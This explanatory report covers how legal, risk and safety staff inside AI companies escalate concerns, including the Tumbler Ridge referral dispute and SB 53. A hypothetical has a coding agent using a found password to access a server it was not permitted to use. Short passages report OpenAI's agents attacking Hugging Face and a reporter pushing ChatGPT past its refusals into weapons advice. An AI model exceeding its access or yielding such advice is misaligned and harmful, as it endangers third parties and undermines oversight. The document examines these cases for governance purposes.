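# How lawyers, risk staff and safety teams inside AI companies raise safety concerns

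## Who watches for danger inside an AI company

Companies that build large AI models employ lawyers, compliance officers, risk analysts and safety researchers, whose work includes noticing when a model or product could hurt someone. They often learn of a problem well before a regulator or a customer does. Most of them have no power to stop anything, but they can escalate a concern, which means passing it to someone with more authority. That person may impose a hold, which stops or delays training, use or release until someone resolves the concern. Management can also override the staff who reviewed the risk and go ahead.

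Who learns of a danger first depends on the danger. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed them from its safety staff. They argue that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". That is probably right for an unreleased model, since safety staff run the tests. It is less obviously right for a product already in use, because a customer's complaint or a letter from a victim's lawyer may sit with support staff or the legal department for weeks before any researcher hears of it.

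### Six functions and their powers

Titles and reporting lines vary from company to company, but the usual pattern looks like this.

| Function | What it sees | Usually reports to | Hold or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal department, under the general counsel (the most senior lawyer) | Launch plans, contracts, complaints, lawsuits, letters from regulators | Chief executive | Advice |
| Compliance team | Hotline reports, breaches of law or company policy | General counsel or chief executive, often with access to the board | Advice; it can open an investigation |
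| Risk function | Risks gathered from many teams, and what those teams are doing about them | Chief executive and the board's risk committee | Advice and challenge; a hold only where company rules provide one |
| Safety team | Test results, misuse, unexpected model behavior | Head of research or another executive | Mostly advice |
| Internal audit | Records of whether reviews took place and whether anyone acted on them | The board's audit committee | No hold; it reports to the board |
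| Board safety committee | What management, auditors and outside reviewers send it | The full board | A hold, if the board has given it that authority |

In an AI company, the people who know most about a danger tend to have the least authority to act on it. A tester who saw a model misbehave usually can't decide whether it launches. The directors could halt the launch, but they meet only a few times a year and read summaries.

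Advice can still carry a lot of weight. If a general counsel writes that a launch would break the law, few chief executives will override that without at least a second opinion. Safety advice tends to carry less weight because no statute sets limits on most model behavior. That is one reason for safety staff to know their company's lawyers, who may be closer to the work than outsiders expect. *Product Counsel, Safety*, a job advertisement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a lawyer who is the first legal contact for security problems and strange AI behavior.

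### The three lines model

Many large companies, especially banks, divide responsibility for risk among three lines. The first line builds the product and manages its risks. The second line supplies expertise and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, checks both and reports to the board rather than to management. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main body, published the best-known version of this model in 2013 and revised it in 2020.

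In a hypothetical test, someone asks a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software on its own, to repair a failing program. The agent finds a stored password in a neighboring folder and uses it to log in to a server it doesn't have permission to use.

The product team is the first line of defense, so it is responsible for fixing the problem. The team removes the password and narrows the agent's access. The problem doesn't recur in 50 more runs of the task, and the team now wants to launch.

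A safety researcher and a lawyer, both in the second line, look at that result. The researcher points out that no password was left exposed in the reruns, so the agent had nothing to steal. Fifty clean runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent that misbehaves 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 50 runs without misbehaving, and customers will run it many thousands of times. The lawyer asks whose server it might be next time and what the customer contract promises about unauthorized access. Neither of them can necessarily stop the launch, but they can object in writing to someone who can.

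Some months later, an internal auditor reviews the file rather than retesting the agent. She asks who answered the researcher's objection, whether the team shipped the version it had tested, and whether other launches went out while a second-line question was still open. She sends her report to the board's audit committee.

AI companies fit this scheme only loosely. Safety researchers often build the safeguards (first-line work) and then judge whether they are good enough (second-line work), so they end up evaluating their own work. Lawyers can also work in both lines, since a lawyer who owns a compliance task is in the first and one who only gives an opinion on it is in the second. Second-line staff also depend on what first-line staff choose to show them, and when there are several layers of checking, people in each layer can assume that another has caught the problem. There is little direct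 evidence, in AI or elsewhere, that the scheme reduces harm. It is mainly useful here for asking who owns a risk, who challenges the owner, and who checks that the challenge happened.

Outside assessors do related work but don't replace the third line, internal audit. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors work within a scope agreed with OpenAI. Internal auditors are employees with a permanent reporting line to the board, and they can also review the company's own decision-making.

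### Three dangers that people weigh differently

Even if all these people agree on the facts about the coding agent, they may disagree about how bad it is because they measure different things.

The first danger is legal exposure, meaning what the company could lose in lawsuits, fines or broken contracts. The second is harm to users and bystanders, such as a hospital whose server an AI agent disrupts. The third is catastrophic harm, which could happen if a more capable successor to that agent helped an attacker take down a power grid or evaded its developer's control. Legal exposure and harm often occur separately. A copyright claim can be very expensive even if nobody gets hurt, and a bystander who never learns that an AI system caused the damage won't sue.

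A company's potential loss differs most from the total harm when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. But a company worth $50 billion cannot lose more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $5 million, a twentieth of the expected harm. A lawyer or risk analyst who correctly adds up the company's exposure will therefore understate the danger, even in good faith. Safety staff, meanwhile, argue about events with no precedent or claims history, so their probabilities are easy to dispute.

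Even the word "catastrophic" means different things in different documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses it in its plain sense for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and the company handles statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists the risks that California law requires large developers to assess. These include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, AI systems that evade control, and AI systems that commit extortion or theft on their own. So the coding agent's break-in might interest the people who handle California compliance but fall well short of the harms the company's main safety policy is meant to address. Someone raising a concern needs to know which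 definition the recipient is using.

### Safety frameworks and SB 53

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic piloted the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had become the first to reach the "Critical" threshold, for cybersecurity.

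SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was signed in September 2025. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that California and EU safety rules govern. Large developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have stricter duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law also sets duties concerning incident reports and whistleblowers.

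Because the law holds a company to its own framework, a company that softens the framework also softens part of its legal duty. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. It still promises to delay in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors, but a safety researcher can no longer rely on the original 2023 commitment in a dispute.

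### Who holds these roles

OpenAI has two safety bodies with similar names, one internal and one on its board. The internal Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from several departments. It judges whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. AiNews reports that the group can recommend delay but leadership makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee, led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits above management. One Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), says this committee has the final say on new models. Christiano (2026), writing as a new member of the committee in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, describes its job more loosely as overseeing risk management. Both accounts can be true if management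 makes the ordinary decisions and the committee can stop them.

It is less clear who does the measuring at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on its way. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices line up with SB 53 and the European rules.

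Anthropic gives much of this responsibility to one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant training and release decisions, interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to act on it. Anthropic does not specify who prevails if they disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The Trust's trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect a majority of its directors under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public. For third-line work, the policy provides for regular internal reviews and a roughly annual outside check on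 procedure, but it does not assign either to an internal audit department.

Job titles in Anthropic's legal department can mislead. In 2025, the general counsel ranked below a chief legal officer, Brian Israel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Taps New General Counsel Amid AI Firm’s Funding Push* (2025). Legal Business' *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role* reports that Elena Leichty has since become general counsel. One deputy general counsel leads about a dozen lawyers, according to WilmerHale's *Redefining the In-House Role in the AI Era* (2026).

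For the other four companies, METR's comparison from December 2025 gives the commitments.

| Company | Framework | Main risks covered | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Yes | Yes |
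| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, loss of control | Yes | None listed |

A company can commit to halting without identifying who can give the order. All four frameworks have provisions on accountability, and employees at these companies would do well to find out which person or committee has that authority before they need to know.

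### Five steps from noticing to acting

Once we know who holds which job, we can follow a concern through the company. Somebody has to notice the danger and record it, and the record has to reach a person who can decide what to do. That person has to judge the concern on its merits, rather than on who sent it or what it would cost to address. Then the company has to act on the judgment.

If a concern has to pass through five steps, and each works 80% of the time independently of the others, only about 33% of concerns make it all the way. Making one step perfect raises that to only 41%. To get 80% of concerns through, each step would have to work about 96% of the time. Even if four steps worked 95% of the time, a fifth that worked only 20% of the time would reduce the total to about 16%.

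Real steps are not independent, so multiplying their average pass rates can mislead. Suppose half of all concerns are routine and pass each of five steps 98% of the time. The other half would delay a launch or embarrass an executive, and these pass each step only 62% of the time. The average is still 80%, but about half of all concerns now get through all five steps, compared with 33% if every concern had an 80% chance at each step. Among the routine concerns, 90% get through, compared with 9% of the others. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because the manager who discourages a written record may also decide whether the concern goes any higher.

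Failures late in the chain also affect the earlier steps. Staff who have seen two careful reports go unanswered will probably write fewer, and management may then read the drop in reports as a sign that the product is getting safer.

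## Finding a danger and deciding when to escalate it

Safety teams have several ways of noticing dangers, and most of these methods turn up far more suspicions than real dangers. It is usually harder to decide how sure a reviewer must be before passing a case to management or the police. OpenAI's staff argued about this in June 2025, over a ChatGPT user who went on to kill eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge.

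### How safety teams find dangers

Before a release, safety staff run capability tests. They give the model tasks that stand in for something dangerous, such as breaking into a practice network, and compare its score with the thresholds in the company's safety framework. A low score is less informative than a high one, because the model may have lacked the right tools or instructions, and an attacker with a month to spend may get further than a tester did in an afternoon. Careful testers therefore report how much effort they made along with their results.

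A model may be capable of something dangerous and still refuse to do it. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, checks whether a determined person can get past the refusal. Both staff and outsiders do this testing. In an overview of its safety work, OpenAI (2025) lists a network of outside red teamers, a bug bounty (payment for reporting flaws) and work with the American and British government institutes that test AI.

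People the company didn't ask to test its models also find dangers. In April 2026 a magazine reporter opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to be planning a mass shooting. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the chatbot resisted at first but then gave extensive advice on weapons and tactics, in a conversation of about 20 minutes, before its safeguards took hold again. One conversation proves that this failure can happen, but the safety team would still need to find out how often it does.

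When a product has hundreds of millions of users, people can't read everything, so software screens it first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (models that score text for signs of a violation), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching among the company's tools. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so it makes few mistakes. Classifiers make many more because a horror story, a question about the news and a real plan can use most of the same words. Some warning signs also appear only over time. For example, a question about when a school lets out is harmless on its own but more concerning after three weeks of questions about guns.

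Human reviewers then look at the accounts the software has flagged. At OpenAI, they read the surrounding conversation and check for patterns in the user's behavior. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case. Only a small share of cases reach investigators, who assess them against structured criteria. Investigators may also need to look beyond the chat logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with some AI-written social media posts and led to a self-described community of experts, whose website carried copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia.

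The remaining source is people outside the company, such as users who report a bad answer, relatives worried about someone, and businesses whose servers are under attack. Their reports vary in quality, but they can reveal dangers that monitoring misses. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI took a week to realize that its own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and gone to law enforcement.

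### What a usable finding contains

An executive who must soon decide whether to release a model needs to know more than that it "did something alarming." A usable finding has six parts, illustrated here with an invented example of a chatbot that gives advice on attacks when a user keeps pushing.

| Part | Question it answers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What happened, and can someone else repeat it? | The chatbot gave usable attack advice in 6 of 40 test conversations; transcripts and model version attached |
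| Severity | How bad could it get? | Several deaths, if a user followed the advice |
| Likelihood | How often will it happen in real use? | About 300 conversations a day follow a similar pattern; very few of those users intend harm |
| Uncertainty | What might make this wrong? | The testers wrote all 40 conversations, and real users may be more persistent |
| Recommended action | What should the reader do? | Hold the update until a fix brings the failure rate below 1 in 200 |
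| Deadline | By when? | Thursday noon, because the update goes out on Friday |

Severity and likelihood need separate entries because people who disagree about a danger often disagree about only one of them. The entries should also quantify uncertainty where possible. Six failures in 40 tests is a rate of 15%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 30%. It would take about 600 runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that a fix has brought the rate below 1 in 200.

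When staff raise a concern, they probably leave out a deadline for a reply more often than anything else, because giving one to a superior feels presumptuous. Without a deadline, a manager who never answers has in effect said no, and nobody can tell when that happened.

### A threshold for referring a case

Reviewers face the same questions about a flagged user as about a flawed model, but with less time and worse evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that the user will seriously hurt someone. Let *C* be the damage done by a needless referral to the police, counting harm to the user, wasted police time and lost trust in the product. Let *L* be the damage done by a missed referral.

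If the reviewer refers the case, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the referral is needless with probability 1 − *p*. If the reviewer does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. Referring is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The threshold for referral depends only on the ratio between the harm of a missed attack and the harm of a needless referral. Someone who thinks a missed attack is 9 times as bad as a needless referral should refer a case when the probability of an attack is above 10%. At 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and with *C* = 1 and *L* = 1,000, it is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

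The formula also applies to escalation inside the company. *C* may then be an hour of a manager's time, so the threshold for telling a manager should be far lower than for telling the police.

In an invented example, a company's software flags 10,000 accounts, and 5 of the users will go on to attack someone. Highly accurate human reviewers pick out 4 of the 5 and wrongly select only 2% of the other 9,995, or about 200 people. They refer about 204 accounts, and 4 of those, or about 2%, belong to future attackers.

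The reviewers correctly cleared 98% of the harmless users, but wrong referrals still far outnumber the 4 correct ones because the pile contains about 2,000 harmless users for every attacker. Whether this result is bad depends on *C* and *L*. The comparison below sets *C* = 1 and *L* = 1,000, and makes the generous assumption that the police stop every attacker they hear about.

| Policy | Needless referrals | Missed attackers | Total cost |
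|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Refer the 204 that reviewers selected | 200 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Refer all 10,000 flagged accounts | 9,995 | 0 | 9,995 |

In this example, the best policy by far is to refer only the accounts that human reviewers select, even though 98% of those referrals are wrong. A flagged account selected after careful reading has a 2% chance of leading to an attack, which is twenty times the 0.1% threshold. Sending every flag straight to the police is the worst policy because a flag alone indicates only a 0.05% chance, below the threshold, so the scheme is worthwhile only with human review.

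Referring the 204 means making 50 needless referrals for each correct one, so someone who still objects would have to believe that a missed attack is less than 50 times as bad as a needless referral.

Two of the assumptions are doubtful. Police often can't do much with a tip, and if a referral prevents only one attack in ten, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The 204 accounts are still above that threshold. The harm from each needless referral also grows with the number of referrals, because a police force that can follow up 200 tips properly may be unable to follow up 10,000, and then the good tips get lost among the bad.

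In practice, no reviewer can tell a 0.1% chance of violence from a 0.5% chance by reading one person's messages. But a company can group similar past cases and count how many ended in violence. So the formula is more useful for writing a referral policy than for settling an argument about a particular user.

### What "imminent and credible" implies

OpenAI's stated policy is to notify law enforcement when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. The phrase doesn't specify a probability, but most people would probably read it as well above 0.1%. If a reviewer takes it to mean at least an even chance, the threshold is 50%, which is correct only if *C* equals *L*, meaning that failing to prevent a killing is no worse than sending the police to the wrong house. Even a 10% threshold is correct only if failing to prevent the killing is just 9 times as bad. Hardly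 anyone believes that, so the phrase is hard to defend as a statement about probability.

The word "imminent" is easier to defend when it refers to timing. If an attack is months away, the company may learn more by waiting, and the police may have no lawful way to act on a vague tip today.

Waiting to call the police until a danger becomes imminent helps only if the company keeps watching the user, and companies tend to ban the users who worry them most. A ban stops the product from helping with an attack, but it also stops reviewers from seeing what the person does next. A company that bans an account and then waits will probably never find out if the danger becomes imminent.

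The threshold for escalation may also depend on who is threatened. Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats against its own staff and offices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude, and the company gave police the users' identifying information even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. An innocent explanation is that anyone may report a threat against themselves, and the victim in such cases is easy to identify. Still, a company that reports doubtful threats against its own employees will find it awkward to explain why it needs stronger evidence to report threats against strangers.

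### The Tumbler Ridge case

Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police.

About a dozen employees discussed the case. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that the activity had not met the company's standard, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

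Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed that account, which the company discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and a staff member before killing herself. About 25 other people were hurt.

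The June decision came to light within two weeks, and Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting. Two days after the meeting, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025, based on what it could see at the time (O'Leary, 2026). She added that the company had since loosened its criteria and would refer the same account if it found it today. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an apology to the town in a local newspaper. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary and "grossly insufficient".

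Seven lawsuits followed in federal court in San Francisco at the end of April. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence for not warning the police, and of selling a defective product that reinforced the shooter's violent thoughts instead of challenging them. OpenAI said it has a "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools for violence and had already strengthened its safeguards, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

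Thirty more people who were at the school sued on September 2, adding an allegation about how OpenAI made its decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff has reason to suspect it but no direct knowledge of it. The suits do not name Lehane as a defendant.

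Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department both report to him. He also denied that political or public relations considerations play any part.

British Columbia sued later in September, and it too alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The province's attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history, as Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports. (O'Leary had written in February that the company was cooperating with the police investigation.)

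Kwon's denial covers who made the decision and why, but not whether investigators recommended a referral and somebody above them rejected it, which is roughly what the Journal had reported in February. The two sides may disagree less on that point than they seem to. The plaintiffs say the investigators found a credible threat, while OpenAI says it found no planning that was both credible and imminent. A threat can be credible without being imminent. If that was the case in June, a manager could have rejected the recommendation by applying the company's rule as written, without considering public relations, and the fault would lie mainly in the rule.

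The deaths alone don't show that the June decision was wrong, because a threshold has to work for all the accounts that look alike. If 50 accounts looked as worrying as this one and one user became a killer, the probability was 2%, and OpenAI should have referred all 50. With 5,000 such accounts, the probability would have been 0.02%, and declining to refer them was defensible. Neither O'Leary's letter nor the April post on community safety gives the number of similar accounts. But a dozen employees debated this one, which doesn't happen for every flagged account, so there were probably few like it. The case was therefore probably well above a 0.1% threshold.

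OpenAI asked the court in September, and again on December 7, to dismiss the suits. It argues that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures are evidence that the safeguards often worked, but also that the user kept coming back after refusals, which software can easily count.

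If OpenAI wins on the duty to warn, the gap between its legal exposure and the harm to victims will widen, and an *L* based on exposure alone would set the threshold too high. The public may be able to assess the June evidence directly, because a judge has refused to seal the chat logs in full and will allow only narrow redactions.

### The argument for privacy

The Wall Street Journal also reported on a meeting in which OpenAI staff pushed to alert the authorities more often. The company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year at that time, and its legal team argued for protecting users' privacy, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. The lawyers' argument is serious even after Tumbler Ridge, because it concerns people like the 200 harmless ones in the invented example.

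A needless referral can do a lot of damage, for example by sending armed police to the home of someone in a mental health crisis. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and they held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only the man's own messages, without the chatbot's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but if the accusation is false, it led to the detention of an innocent man.

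An AI company sees little beyond the text a user types. It may not know whether the user owns a gun, writes thrillers or has a history of violence, and it can't hear the user's tone of voice. Police who want a user's data normally have to obtain a legal order first, though OpenAI's policy on government requests makes an exception for emergencies involving "a danger of death or serious physical injury" (OpenAI, 2026). When the company volunteers the information, no judge has reviewed the evidence. ChatGPT also has users in countries where the police treat protest as violence, and a system built to refer potential school shooters to the police could be used against protesters there.

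Police referrals could also discourage suicidal users from talking to a chatbot. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to OpenAI figures from October 2025 in ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). Some of them presumably tell a chatbot because they can't face telling a person. OpenAI's police referrals concern harm to others, but users may not know that. If fear of the police kept even 1% of this group away, 12,000 people a week would lose whatever help the chatbot gives, including its suggestions to call a crisis line. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, made a related point to NPR, warning that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them.

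With a lower threshold, employees and contractors also read more private conversations, most of them innocent. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about this, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats.

All of these are reasons to set *C* higher. But even for someone who cares so much about privacy that a missed attack seems only 20 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold is just under 5%, still far below an even chance. Privacy is therefore a very strong argument against sending unreviewed flags to the police and a strong one against reading more chats than necessary, but a much weaker one against referring a user whom trained reviewers have singled out as worrying.

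Reviewers also have options between staying silent and calling the police. OpenAI already notifies parents in some cases where a teenager shows signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. A company can also consult specialists in behavioral threat assessment, who try to identify and prevent planned attacks. Several of them told Mother Jones (2026) that high-risk cases involving chatbots are increasing. Talking privately with a specialist has a much lower *C* than a police visit, so the threshold for doing it should be much lower too.

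### OpenAI's referral rules since June 2025

OpenAI kept the words "imminent and credible" but changed how its staff apply them. Reviewers no longer need to see a target, a means and a time in the conversation to find a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the automated systems' thresholds.

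O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", so at least some of the loosening seems to have come after the June ban and before the shooting. When a company lowers its threshold, the borderline cases it turned down under the old one are worth reviewing again. There are usually few of them, and somebody has already gathered the evidence. O'Leary does not mention any such review. If OpenAI had done one before February, it might have reported the June account to the police in time.

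On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if that keeps happening. The company promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

If the Journal's figure of 15 to 30 a year counts the same thing, referrals are now roughly 27 to 53 times as frequent as before. User growth probably explains at most a small part of that increase, so OpenAI must have lowered its threshold, improved its detection or both. Rijo points out that the announcement gives no breakdown by country or type of threat, no count of arrests and no figure for an earlier quarter. Without such data, outsiders can't tell whether 2% or 50% of the 200 referrals were right.

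OpenAI reports far more often where the law requires it and the evidence is clearer. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company made 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. That is about 300 times its current rate of police referrals for violence. US law requires companies to report child abuse imagery when they find it. Hash-matching can identify a known image with near certainty, but companies have no comparable way to identify a future shooting.

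Some people want a legal duty to report threats of violence as well. Eby has called for a single Canadian threshold, and Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that mandatory reporting laws are needed. A law would take the choice of *C* and *L* away from a company with a financial interest in the answer. But if the law punished a company for every attack it failed to report and never for a needless referral, the company's safest course would be to report almost everyone its software flags, which was the worst of the three policies in the invented example.

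## Putting a safety concern in writing

OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs disagree about what the company's investigators recommended in June 2025 and who turned them down. A dated memo would settle most of that dispute. It might also have changed the decision, because a manager finds it harder to dismiss a written recommendation with a name and a deadline than a worried remark in a meeting. But the plaintiffs could use such a memo to prove that the company knew of the danger and did nothing.

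In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents before trial, a process called discovery. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect countless court fights over AI, with "a historic paper trail to tap".

Internal documents have already been used in court against a social media company. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay $6 million to a young woman who said their apps were addictive by design. Her lawyers showed the jury internal documents in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and other executives described efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories,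 according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The documents about attracting children were business plans, so a ban on written safety warnings would not have kept them from the jury.

### Whether a written warning costs the company more

Suppose a spoken warning leads to a fix 30% of the time and a written one 80% of the time. The danger then goes unfixed 70% of the time after a spoken warning and 20% of the time after a written one. If an unfixed danger hurts someone, the company will probably pay more when a document proves that it knew, partly because a jury may add punitive damages. The written warning is still cheaper for the company on average as long as the document makes the bill less than 3.5 times as large (70 ÷ 20).

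Now suppose the company ignores most warnings, and a written one raises the chance of a fix only from 30% to 35%. Writing is then cheaper only if *k* is below 0.7/0.65, or about 1.08. For this company, almost any extra penalty for knowing about the danger makes written warnings cost more than they save.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the cost of the fix. The value of *k* may also be too high, since a witness can testify about a spoken warning. Still, a company that sees written warnings mainly as a liability probably doesn't expect to act on many of them. *k* hardly matters to the people the product might hurt, because they are better off whenever writing makes a fix more likely.

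### What attorney-client privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep some communications out of court. The communication has to be confidential, its purpose has to be getting or giving legal advice, and the lawyer involved has to be acting as a lawyer. The company has to prove that the privilege applies. The privilege belongs to the company rather than to the employee who wrote the message, so a safety researcher can't rely on it for personal protection or give it up on the company's behalf.

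In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the leading case on attorney-client privilege for companies, the Supreme Court said the privilege extends "only to communications and not to facts". If a tester tells a lawyer that a chatbot gave attack advice in 6 of 40 tests, the message may be privileged, but a plaintiff's lawyer can still ask the tester under oath how often the chatbot failed.

Some employees misread that line and think that copying a lawyer on an email protects everything in it from disclosure, while some plaintiffs think it entitles them to a lawyer's file. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who cited it to seek the notes of a county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. In *Upjohn* itself, the Court held that the privilege protected lawyers' notes where they revealed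 what employees had told the lawyers. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, covers material that lawyers prepare for litigation.

Under the crime-fraud exception, a company loses the privilege for advice it used to further a crime or fraud. Some judges extend the exception to other serious misconduct, such as destroying evidence. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit over AI training, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to apply the exception to a document written after the alleged crime was complete, because the plaintiffs had cited no authority for doing so.

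### Meta's research on teenagers

The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young users. Meta handed over documents that included four sets of messages in which its researchers discussed what company lawyers had told them. The District's lawyers pointed out that the messages might contain legal advice, and Meta demanded them back.

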